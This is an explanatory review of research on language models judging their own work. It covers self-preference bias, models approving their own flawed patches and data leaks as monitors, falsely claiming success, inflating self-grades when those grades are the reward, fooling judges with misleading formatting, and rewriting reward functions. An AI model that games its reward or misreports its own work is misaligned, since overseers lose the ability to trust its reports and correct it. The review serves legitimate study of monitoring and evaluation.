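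A stronger model may be even less useful as a judge of its own work. Lu and colleagues found that more accurate models accepted more of their own wrong solutions, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Reasoning training had a similar effect on Qwen models. One explanation is that newer models already check their work while solving. Qwen3 did so in 96 percent of its outputs, compared with 1 to 2 percent for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. The remaining mistakes are then ones that the model's own checks missed, so another check of the same kind would catch few of them. Part of the contrast may also arise because the figures for other families include errors by weaker models, which may be easier to detect.

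Tools and program runs can supply facts that don't depend on a model's guesses. When terminal agents' checks indicated an error, the error was real 93 percent of the time, according to Luo and colleagues. But a test only helps if a wrong answer would fail it. A calculator would confirm that 60 − 10 − 8 = 42 even though the bundle costs 16 dollars.

The factory simulations had the same weakness. Checking that each program ran caught none of the errors in 216 attempts. Eight tests of the programs' behaviour, such as whether items disappeared or a resource worked while its station was stopped, caught 16 of the 30 silent errors, but not those that came from misreading the specification. The researchers also found a mistake in a human expert's published model, but only because independently built models disagreed with it.

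### What training can do about a blind spot

In grounded self-verification, the answer key can reveal a blind spot during training. But if GRPO compares only critiques of the same solution, as in Zhang and colleagues' method, the model learns nothing when all eight critiques mistakenly approve the answer 42. GRPO-Verif can avoid this by comparing verdicts on different solutions, and LaSeR can avoid it by adjusting the model's score directly. With either method, the model can still learn only about the kinds of mistakes that occur on problems with an answer key.

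## Do models judge their own work too kindly?

A judge that makes the same mistakes as a solver can approve bad work without favouritism. A judge might also grade work more leniently because it produced that work. This favouritism is hard to measure because a model's own answer is sometimes better. Three effects can look alike, and Tim's cable problem, where the right answer is 34, shows how they differ.

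| Effect | Example |
|---|---|
| Deserved preference | The model answered 34 and another model answered 42. The model prefers its own answer, which is better. |
| Self-preference | Both models answered 42, with equally good explanations. The model rates its own answer higher. |
| Self-attribution bias | The model gives a solution that reaches 42 a 3 out of 10 in a user's message, but a 7 when the same solution appears as its own earlier turn. |

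Counting votes can't separate deserved preference from self-preference. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five open models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and then judge pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. When DeepSeek-V3 compared its own answers with other models' answers, it chose its own 73 percent of the time, although its own was right only 66 percent of the time. The gap of 7 points understates the problem. If $d$ is the share of its right answers that it chose, and $u$ the share of its wrong ones, then

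$$0.73 = 0.66\,d + 0.34\,u$$

If DeepSeek-V3 always chose its own right answers, it must also have chosen 21 percent of its wrong ones. If it chose only 90 percent of the right ones, that figure rises to 40 percent. Researchers therefore often look only at cases where the judge's own answer is worse.

### Does recognition cause the preference?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that GPT-4 could distinguish its own text from human writing. Models that recognized their own news summaries more reliably also favoured them more, and fine-tuning strengthened both tendencies.

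Mahbub and Feng found a similar link in newer models. In a separate conversation, they asked each judge which of two answers it had written. When the judge's own answer was wrong, the correlation between identifying that answer as its own and preferring it was 0.63.

A model may prefer an answer because it recognizes it as its own, or claim to have written an answer because it rates it highly. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models and found that they often claimed whichever text they rated higher. The models recognized their own text almost perfectly when the other text came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a much stronger one. Most still beat chance when the other model was equally strong, so quality can't be the whole explanation.

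To test whether recognizing their own text makes models favor it, the researchers trained three models to recognize their own text, then had them rank responses to 805 instructions. After training on side-by-side examples from ordinary chats, GPT-OSS-20B ranked its own responses 0.76 places higher on average than before, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B mostly ranked its own responses lower. When the researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B to claim the Qwen model's text as its own, it ranked the Qwen responses 1.14 places higher.

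This suggests that believing it wrote a text can make a model prefer that text. But a model trained to pick certain text when asked who wrote it may learn to pick that text whatever the question. The shifts were largest when the training questions most resembled the judging task, which also fits this simpler explanation.

### Bias or poor judgment?

A model's wrong answers tend to come from questions it finds hard, and it will probably be bad at judging anyone's answers to them. Suppose a model wrongly answered 42 and has to choose between its own solution and one that reaches 34. If it can't solve the problem and chooses at random, it will pick its own wrong answer half the time. A study that counted those choices as self-preference would report a rate of 50 percent, even though authorship didn't affect them.

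Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a baseline for this. They kept the judge, the question and the better answer the same, and replaced the judge's own worse answer with a worse answer from another model. The bias is the difference between the two results:

$$\Delta = P(\text{picks own worse answer}) - P(\text{picks another model's worse answer})$$

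They applied the baseline to 37,448 comparisons in experiments from four earlier papers, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues. On average, 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference also appeared when the worse answer came from another model. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The table shows some of the most persistent biases and two that disappeared.

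| Task | Judge | Picks own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Chat instructions | Gemma-2-9B | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Competition mathematics | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| News summaries | GPT-4 | 47.2% | −22.8 |

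The negative figure for GPT-4 means it picked other models' worse summaries more often than its own. Panickssery and colleagues had found their evidence in news summaries, so the baseline removes the effect in its original setting. However, Roytburg and colleagues relied on GPT-5 to decide which summaries were better. The mathematics figure for Qwen2.5-72B also rests on only 20 problems, because strong models make few mistakes there.

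The remaining bias can be larger than the average of 89.6 percent suggests. Suppose a judge picks its own wrong answer 60 percent of the time and another model's wrong answer 40 percent of the time. By this method, two-thirds of its self-preference comes from poor judgment, yet the judge is still 50 percent more likely to pick a wrong answer when it is the judge's own. The average also combines judges that have a large remaining bias with judges that have none or a negative one.

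The remaining bias may not come from the judge recognizing its own work. If the judge wrongly answered 42 and the other model answered 30, the judge may prefer 42 because it repeats its mistake when grading. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by using only replacement answers that matched the judge's wrong answer, and got consistent but less precise results.

### Judging against a checklist

Checklists leave less room for taste, since the judge only decides whether a response meets each requirement. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges this way. They looked at requirements that a response had failed and compared how often each judge passed them anyway:

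$$R = \frac{\text{false acceptance rate on own responses}}{\text{average false acceptance rate on unrelated models' responses}}$$

On LiveCodeBench, the judge had to predict whether a program would pass each test. The ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while several other judges were close to 1. Overall, 97 percent of GPT-5's verdicts were right, so its ratio is probably high partly because it rarely judged other models' failures to be passes. A ratio of 20 could mean rates of 20 percent and 1 percent, or 2 percent and 0.1 percent.

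GPT-5's errors may also be harder to spot because it writes better code. The researchers therefore grouped programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three groups that were hardest to judge.

This control doesn't rule out shared mistakes. If GPT-5 misunderstood a task when it wrote the program, it would probably misunderstand it again when predicting the test results, even if the failure was obvious to the other judges. Results on simpler requirements fit that explanation. On instructions that are hard to misunderstand, such as avoiding commas, GPT-5's ratio was 1.47 (confidence interval 0.48 to 2.53), and only two of the 12 judges had a ratio clearly above 1.

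The bias can affect rankings when the requirements are subjective. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points higher on a 100-point scale than its general leniency would predict, and the smallest Gemma model scored itself almost 11 points higher. There was no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues measured both differences against a majority vote of five other models or model relatives. The two Llama judges, however, were less likely to overrate their own responses than those of unrelated models.

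Self-preference could also matter in office work, where a model may have to choose between its own output and a person's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch tests that included graphic design and planning research projects, work with no simple right answer. If a model chose its own version over a better human one, that alone wouldn't prove self-preference. The model might not understand why the human version is better, in which case it would choose any model's version over it. Replacing the model's own output with similar work from another model, as in Roytburg and colleagues' baseline, would show how much the preference depends on authorship.

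### The same patch in a different part of the conversation

AI agents often review their own code or decide whether their own next action is safe. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate the same work differently depending on where it appears in the conversation. Because the work doesn't change, its quality and style can't explain a difference in the ratings.

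In the main coding test, a model wrote a patch for a real software issue and rated the patch's correctness from 0 to 10. The project's own tests determined whether the patch worked. The rating was collected in three formats. In the baseline, the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the second format, it appeared as the model's own earlier turn. In the third, the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response.

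| Where the patch appears | AUROC |
|---|---|
| User's message in a fresh conversation | 0.99 |
| Model's own earlier turn | 0.92 |
| Same response as the rating | 0.89 |

An AUROC of 0.99 means that if the model compares 100 pairs of patches, each with one working and one broken patch, it ranks about one pair wrongly. When it rates the patch in the same response, it gets 11 wrong. Ratings rose more for broken patches, where an accurate review matters most, than for working ones.

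Other tests concerned safety. The researchers planted instructions in code comments to introduce security flaws, and kept only the patches where the model obeyed. In one test, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the patch was presented as its own work. In a simulated company, an AI assistant could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of an actual leak 9 or 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Changes this large in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

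Stating who wrote the patch mattered much less. In a fresh conversation, the average rating usually varied by less than half a point out of ten, whether the model was told that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. The bias appeared when the patch was in the model's own part of the conversation. Khullar and colleagues suggest that training models to behave consistently may make them stand by what they have already done, but they didn't test this.

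Zhang and colleagues' 2025 joint training method presents a solution as the model's own earlier turn, which is one of the formats that produced the bias in these results. But the training also compares each verdict with the answer key, so it penalizes wrong approvals in that format. That might remove the bias on problems like those in training. Testing a jointly trained model in both formats would show whether it does.

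### Why tests on fixed examples look too good

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of actions taken by other models or people. The set is easy to reuse and lets developers compare monitors on the same cases. But these tests can miss self-attribution bias, because the monitor didn't produce any of the actions.

Khullar and colleagues showed this by inserting other models' code into a model's earlier turn, as if the model had written it. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated code by GPT-5, its AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats that presented the code as its own. Across all pairings of judge and author, the bias occurred mostly when both were the same model. It seems to depend on something about the code a model actually wrote, as well as on the code's place in the conversation.

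A developer who saw only the fixed examples would conclude that a follow-up question works as well as a fresh conversation. The follow-up question also takes less compute, because the system can reuse its earlier processing of the conversation. The developer might then choose an approval threshold that doesn't work well in actual use.

To see how much this could matter, suppose the ratings of working and broken patches follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

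$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to a distance of 3.29 and an AUROC of 0.89 to 1.73. On the fixed examples, a threshold that passes 5 percent of broken patches would pass 95 percent of working ones. If the model then inflates the ratings of its own broken patches by the difference of 1.56 standard deviations, 46 percent of them will pass. Real ratings won't follow these curves exactly, but the example shows how an AUROC that still looks respectable can hide a large rise in false acceptances.

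The bias can appear even when models rate fixed examples of actions they didn't produce. Ratings shifted in a test of 200 computer-use scenarios, including phishing emails and fake support calls. The effect was inconsistent on essays written by others, and seven of the ten models judged an essay more harshly on average when it was presented as their own. Khullar and colleagues used fairly simple tasks, so the size of the bias in long agent sessions is unknown.

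### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy for self-attribution bias is to move the work into a fresh conversation and present it in a user's message. In the coding test, this restored an AUROC of 0.99. It takes more compute, because the model has to process the material again, and it doesn't help with mistakes the model would make in any conversation.

Asking the judge to think for longer is a less reliable remedy. Khullar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different reasoning budgets and found no consistent effect on the bias. Roytburg and colleagues had judges reason step by step before choosing, which reduced self-preference in some cases but increased it in Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort didn't reduce self-preference on simple instructions. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

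Mahbub and Feng tried to disguise a judge's own answer by having another model replace two of its words with synonyms. The judges then recognized their answers less often and were less likely to prefer them when those answers were wrong. The edits didn't seem to make the answers worse, since people rated the original and edited versions as equal in quality. The edits also had much less effect on judges that hadn't written either answer.

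A more thorough disguise instead increased both recognition and harmful self-preference. The researchers had each judge rewrite the competing answer in its own style, so that both answers would look like its own work. Without a difference in style, the judges apparently chose the answer they agreed with and labeled it as their own. A disguise could remove this kind of preference only by changing what the answer says.

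In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead changed the judge's internal activations, a technique called steering. One version takes the average difference between the activations behind unbiased and biased votes, then adds it to the model's activations while it judges. The other uses optimization to find what to add. They tested both on Llama 3.1 8B, which compared its own news summaries with those of GPT-3.5. Three models from other families decided which summary was better.

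Both versions could reverse 97 percent of the votes in which the judge chose its own summary over a better one. A prompt that warned the judge about self-preference reversed none of them. But steering also reversed many correct votes. The last column below applies the measured rates to a made-up set of 100 votes. The judge wrongly chose its own summary in 30 of them, rightly chose its own in 40, and rightly chose the other one in 30, so 70 votes were correct before steering.

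| Method | Wrong votes for own summary reversed | Right votes for own summary reversed | Right votes for other summary reversed | Correct votes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by average difference | 97% | 87% | 23% | 57 |
| Steering by optimization | 97% | 47% | 50% | 65 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred votes | 49% | 11% | 8% | 78 |

The average-difference version of steering mostly pushes the judge toward the other summary, whether or not it is better. In this example, both versions of steering make the judge less accurate. Fine-tuning helps overall, though it corrects only half of the bias. Steering would do better if a larger share of the votes were wrong. The steering results come from prompts that hid who wrote each summary.

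### Training a model to admit failure

Developers can also reward a model for reporting its own faults, as DeepSeekMath-V2's training did for proofs. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, describes a more general approach that explicitly rewards the model's report on its own conduct. Khullar and colleagues point out that a confession presents the work as the model's own, as do the formats in which they found bias. A reward for accurate reports could counteract that bias, but only for faults that the training process can detect.

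Without such a reward, how often a model admits failure can depend on chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples that included reports of failure. They then trained it on Countdown with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers, and repeated this training 20 times. The resulting models solved between 34 and 49 percent of the test problems and admitted between 26 and 90 percent of their failures. Across the runs, the standard deviation of the admission rate was 3.9 times that of the solve rate.

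After training, ten runs had a higher admission rate than the starting model and ten had a lower one. The models sometimes said nothing about a failure, but in 9 to 28 percent of failures, depending on the run, they falsely claimed success.

Tiny differences between runs led to very different admission rates. In one test, the researchers kept the random seed and the data the same and changed only how the software divided each batch, which alters rounding. Admission rates ranged from 19 to 85 percent. In another, they copied a model halfway through training and continued training it ten times from that point with different random samples. Rates ranged from 11 to 88 percent, though this was the widest spread in eight such tests.

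The model's failure to recognize its mistakes doesn't fully explain the differences. When Feng and colleagues inserted a message saying that a verifier had found the answer wrong, admissions didn't become more consistent. Supplying the first few words of a report had a larger effect. They also tested a phrase unrelated to failure, "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined whether to use it, its frequency varied from 0 to 90 percent between runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly by the end of training. Behaviour that the training doesn't specify, such as admitting failure, seems to drift.

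Their remedy is a KL penalty, applied only to failed answers in the correct format, that keeps the model's responses close to the starting model's. With the penalty, admission rates varied much less between runs. The solve rate fell for the 1.5-billion-parameter model but rose slightly for a 7-billion-parameter one. Because the penalty preserves the starting model's reporting habits, it helps only if that model already admits its failures.

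## What happens when the model's own grade becomes its reward?

A self-grading model can raise its reward by writing answers that it grades more highly or by giving higher grades to the answers it already writes. The reward is the same in both cases, so the details of the training algorithm determine how strongly training favors each.

### Better answers or kinder grades

Let $g_\theta(x,y)$ be the average grade, from 0 to 1, that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives its own answer $y$ to a problem $x$. When this grade is the reward, the expected reward is the average grade over all the answers the model might write:

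$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, g_\theta(x,y)$$

Changing the parameters changes both the probabilities and the grades. By the product rule, the gradient (the direction that raises the reward fastest) is a sum of two parts:

$$\nabla J = \underbrace{\sum_y g_\theta(x,y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}_{\text{write higher-graded answers}} + \underbrace{\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla g_\theta(x,y)}_{\text{grade more generously}}$$

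Writing higher-graded answers means writing better ones only if the grades are accurate. Grading more generously never improves an answer.

Suppose the model answers Tim's cable problem correctly with 34 a quarter of the time and incorrectly with 42 otherwise. It gives 34 an average grade of 0.9 and 42 an average grade of 0.6, so its expected reward is 0.675. Raising the probability of the right answer by one percentage point adds 0.003 to the reward. Raising the average grade for the wrong answer by 0.01 adds 0.0075, two and a half times as much. How easily training can make either change depends on the network, but a model that is usually wrong can raise its reward a lot by giving its wrong answers higher grades.

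Generous grading also weakens the incentive to answer well. Switching from 42 to 34 raises the reward by the difference between their grades, here 0.3, and that difference shrinks as the grade for 42 rises. Once every answer gets full marks, the expected reward is 1 no matter how often the model is right.

### Three ways to use the grade

In practice, the model writes an answer and then a grade, and the developer decides which tokens the update applies to. Suppose the baseline is 0.6, and the model answers 42 and gives itself a 1, for an advantage of +0.4. If the update includes the grade tokens, it makes both the answer 42 and the grade of 1 more likely. Over many samples, such updates follow both parts of the gradient.

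The developer can instead treat the grade as a fixed number and train the model only on the answer. This removes the direct incentive to grade generously. But the same parameters produce the answers and the grades, so this training still changes the grading, and nothing corrects it if it becomes more lenient. LaSeR uses the model's own scores in this way for a tenth of its advantage, but it also keeps training those scores against the answer key.

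A frozen copy of the model can't become more lenient. The solver can still learn to write answers that the copy overrates.

| Use of the grade | Training directly rewards generous grades | The grader can change | Overrated answers earn extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update includes the grade tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed number from the current model | No | Yes, as a side effect | Yes |
| Fixed number from a frozen copy | No | No | Yes |

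Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) call the problem with shared parameters "gradient coupling" in *Soft-SVeRL*. They trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, to follow instructions, with checklist verdicts as the reward. When the model judged itself without safeguards, its score on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent in 400 steps. They call this pattern always-yes collapse. With a frozen copy of the starting model as judge, the score was almost unchanged at 73.8 percent after 200 steps, so freezing the judge didn't make its grades useful for training. A better judge, GPT-OSS-20B, raised the score to 82.4 percent with the same checklists.

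### Wireheading and reward hacking

Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing what the reward is supposed to encourage. The term comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gives a simple example with small reinforcement-learning agents. The agents solved a puzzle called DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs, but in only 2 when they also had an action that tampered with their reward.

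*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) treats wireheading as a kind of reward hacking, a category that also includes exploiting a badly designed reward without interfering with how it is measured. By this definition, a model that learns to give 42 a higher grade is wireheading, while one that learns to fool a frozen judge with a more persuasive argument for 42 is reward hacking without wireheading. When the current model does the grading, a single update can teach it both behaviors.

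The two problems need different remedies. A more accurate judge leaves the model fewer errors to exploit, but even a very accurate one is little use if training can change its verdicts.

### When inflating the grade is the best strategy

Africa and Ting prove a short result about when an agent does best by manipulating its reward. The agent repeatedly chooses actions and receives a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on what it observes and not directly on the true state of the world. The proof assumes that

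- one action, $a_w$, always produces the maximum observed reward of 1
- actions that only do the task have an expected reward of at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is below 1
- $a_w$ is available in every situation.

Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total expected reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then acting as well as possible. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. An agent that always chooses $a_w$ gets $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible total. An agent that starts with a task action gets at most $r_{\text{task}}$ now and the same maximum rewards afterwards. Subtracting the two totals cancels the later rewards, so the advantage of $a_w$ over any task action is at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$.

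If honest work earns a reward of at most 0.9 per round, the agent gets at least 0.1 less each round than it would from $a_w$, however much it values future reward. For a self-grading model, $a_w$ is any answer followed by a perfect grade.

The result describes the best possible strategy, which training may not find. It also doesn't predict that answers will get worse, because a correct answer and nonsense both earn a reward of 1 if they get a perfect grade. The assumption about task actions fails if the model can always answer correctly, because honest grading then earns the full reward too.

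### Testing the incentive

Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: judging whether film reviews are positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. They compared three conditions.

| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | True score |
| Honest | Yes | True score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's grade |

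Training used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that compares each reward with a running average of earlier ones. It ran for 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples, and the updates covered both the answer and the grade tokens.

Inflation was clearest in summarization. In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward approached 1 while its true score stayed near 0.05, compared with a true score of about 0.20 in the Control condition. Its grades exceeded its true scores by about 0.92. In the Honest condition, where the grades did not affect the reward, they still exceeded the true scores by about 0.55.

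The Honest and Selfgrade conditions use the same self-grading prompt, so the 0.37 difference in their excess comes from changing the reward. The excess can grow because grades rise or because true scores fall. If the Honest model's true score was also about 0.20, its average grade was about 0.75, compared with 0.97 under Selfgrade. Higher grades would then account for 0.22 of the difference and worse summaries for 0.15.

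The change in reward also has two parts. Under Selfgrade, the model controls its own reward and no longer receives the true score, which could have taught it to summarize better. Control over the reward is the natural explanation for the higher grades, but the missing true score could explain some of the difference in summary quality. Using the grade as the reward but leaving the grade's tokens out of the update would help separate these effects.

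The excess of 0.55 in the Honest condition doesn't necessarily mean the model graded too generously. The true score was ROUGE, which measures how many words or phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words. The Honest condition also doesn't train the model to grade honestly, because a wrong answer earns the same reward whatever grade follows it, so the model never learns that a high grade was a mistake. None of the three conditions is grounded self-verification, which would reward the model for giving grades that match the true score.

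Inflation was smaller on the other tasks, at about 0.20 for film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make manipulation more attractive because honest work earns less reward. Another, simpler reason is that a grade can't exceed 1, so a model that is right 80 percent of the time can't inflate its average grade by more than 0.20. Mistral still reached 75 percent accuracy on arithmetic under Selfgrade while inflating its grades, whereas Llama mostly abandoned the tasks.

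### When the grade is only a number

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested the less direct method. They asked Qwen3-4B-Base whether its answers to GSM8K problems were correct and used the log probability of "Yes" as the reward. They applied the update only to the answer. Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90, almost as quickly as with the answer key. Some of this gain may have come from learning to finish with an answer in the required format. At first, it made little difference whether the current model or a frozen copy graded the answers.

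When the self-grading model was trained for much longer, its accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. Its solutions became formulaic, repeated their final answers and included phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Accuracy also peaked and then declined with two frozen judges from other model families, so training can exploit a grader even if the grader doesn't change. However, the longer runs always included the current model as a judge, so we can't tell from them how much changes in its grading contributed.

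A frozen grader can even fail sooner than one that changes with the model. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment that rewarded a model for confidence in its own output. The model learned to exploit the frozen grader after about 100 steps, while the changing grader held up for 150. In other, longer experiments, the changing grader collapsed too.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) separates changes in the answers from changes in the grader. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote several answers to each GSM8K problem and judged them without an answer key. Zhou then trained it to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The model's instructions suppressed long reasoning, which kept accuracy low. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers it approved rose from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy stayed near 20 percent.

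Zhou then had the original, untrained judge grade wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 problems, it accepted 65 percent of the wrong answers from before training and 89 percent of those from after. The judge was the same, so the answers must have become more convincing. Training with the same algorithm and data, but rewarding answers that matched the answer key, didn't increase approval beyond accuracy.

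Even in the control, which used the answer key, accuracy rose by only about three percentage points, so the model could have gained little from any reward under these conditions. The flat accuracy under self-grading is therefore weaker evidence against it than the rise in the model's approval of its own answers. A developer watching only those grades would have wrongly concluded that the model had improved a lot.

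The effect doesn't always appear. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, approval rose without a gain in accuracy in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

The same thing can happen without training. Zhou had a small Qwen3 model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and select the ones it judged correct. Its approval rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points with one program per problem and by 59 points with 16 to choose from, although the chosen programs passed their tests only slightly more often (29 percent instead of 27). Choosing the highest-graded answers favours overrated ones, and reinforcement learning applies this selection repeatedly.

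### Why self-grading works on some puzzles

Simonds and Lopez had more success when they rewarded models using the models' own grades for their answers to Countdown puzzles and integrals. This worked nearly as well as training with a formal checker. But with weaker judging prompts, the grades diverged from whether the answers were correct.

One reason for the success is that these answers are easy to check. Suppose a Countdown puzzle asks for 64 from the numbers 3, 5 and 8, and the model answers $8 \times (3 + 5)$. The judge only has to do the arithmetic and check that each number appears once. Similarly, it can check an integral by differentiating it. Neither check requires the judge to find a solution or trust the solver's reasoning. For Tim's problem, however, the judge has to interpret the word "each" again.

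An easy check helps only if the judge carries it out. Simonds and Lopez found that solvers soon learned to fool smaller judges with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations. GPT-4o resisted these tricks under various prompts, but it was a separate model whose parameters stayed fixed during training. A good prompt can direct a judge to do the calculation instead of grading the answer on its appearance, and a capable judge is more likely to calculate correctly.

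The solver's accuracy matters too. If $c$ is the share of answers that are right, $f$ the false acceptance rate and $m$ the share of right answers that the judge rejects, the approval rate exceeds accuracy by

$$(1-c)f - cm$$

This can never be more than $1-c$, the share of answers that are wrong. Zhou's results show how much the available room for inflation varied:

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible excess | Excess after training |
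|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K without long reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K without long reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, variations on GSM8K with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 |

The last two columns are in percentage points. The excess can be small even when the model is a poor judge. When the model could reason at length, it still accepted 54 percent of its wrong answers after training, but it gave few wrong answers. Self-grading therefore looks safest where the model already does well and riskiest on hard problems, where developers most need a substitute for an answer key.

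### Do these results apply to larger models?

Africa and Ting's experiment is small, using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and it makes grade inflation unusually easy because a model can earn full marks by changing a single number. A developer could leave that number out of the update or require a written critique. The experiment therefore shows that the incentive can shape behaviour when there are no safeguards, but not how often this would happen in a carefully designed system.

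*Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for the objection. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on medical conversations from HealthBench and had the current version of the model grade its own responses, treating each grade as a fixed number. GPT-4.1 graded the final test.

| Training | Score on the hard subset of HealthBench |
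|---|---|
| None | 0.147 |
| Frozen copy as grader | 0.446 |
| Current model as grader, two settings | 0.486 and 0.500 |

The current model worked better as the grader during training than the frozen copy did, and its agreement with physicians' judgments didn't decline, so self-grading doesn't always collapse. But each conversation came with its own list of criteria from physicians, about 11 on average, and the model had to decide only whether a response met them. Such a list supplies much of the information that an answer key would. Before training, the model also graded its own responses more generously than GPT-4.1 did, giving them 0.288 compared with 0.147.

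In Zhou's experiments, a larger model alone offered little protection. After self-grading with a 14-billion-parameter model, the share of wrong answers that the untrained judge accepted rose from 60 to 89 percent. Zhou's models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and nobody has published the same comparison at the larger scale.

More capable models could also find new ways to influence their grades. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. In less than 1 percent of new tests, some models then rewrote their own reward functions, though no one had trained them to do so. The review cautions that such an artificial series of tasks may not arise in ordinary training. In August 2026, the independent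 evaluator METR concluded that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had tried to learn how they were scored, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

Africa and Ting add that removing the grade from the reward may not be enough for a model that understands its situation. If people use its self-assessments to decide whether to deploy it, the model could have a reason to inflate them even when they don't affect its training. Their experiments don't test this.

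## Can agreement among a model's own answers replace a grade?

A developer without an answer key can also train a model without asking it to grade its own answers. The model answers the same problem many times, and training rewards the most common answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains directly on a test's questions, without the answers. Other methods reward a model for confidence as it writes. These methods leave no written grade to inflate, but the model can still raise its reward by agreeing with itself more often or becoming more confident, whether or not it is right.

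### Rewarding the most common answer

Suppose the model tries Tim's cable problem eight times. It misreads "each" in five attempts and answers 42, and in the other three it gives the right answer, 34. The label is set by majority vote, so it is 42, and a program marks all eight attempts against it as if it came from an answer key. The rewards have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of about 0.48.

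| Answer | Attempts | GRPO advantage with the vote | GRPO advantage with the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 5 | +0.77 | −0.77 |
| 34 | 3 | −1.29 | +1.29 |

When the attempts give only two different answers and the vote picks the wrong one, the advantages based on the vote are the exact opposite of those based on the answer key, so the update pushes the model toward its mistake. If five attempts had given 34, the vote would have matched the key, and training on either would have worked equally well.

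Taking more attempts doesn't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 34, but the model has a 55 percent chance of answering 42 and a 45 percent chance of answering 34. With ties broken at random, a vote among eight attempts picks 34 about 39 percent of the time, and a vote among 64 picks it about 21 percent of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes errors caused by too few attempts from errors that occur because the model's most likely answer is wrong. Extra attempts reduce only the first kind, which in this example is the only reason the vote ever picks 34.

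### Rewarding confidence

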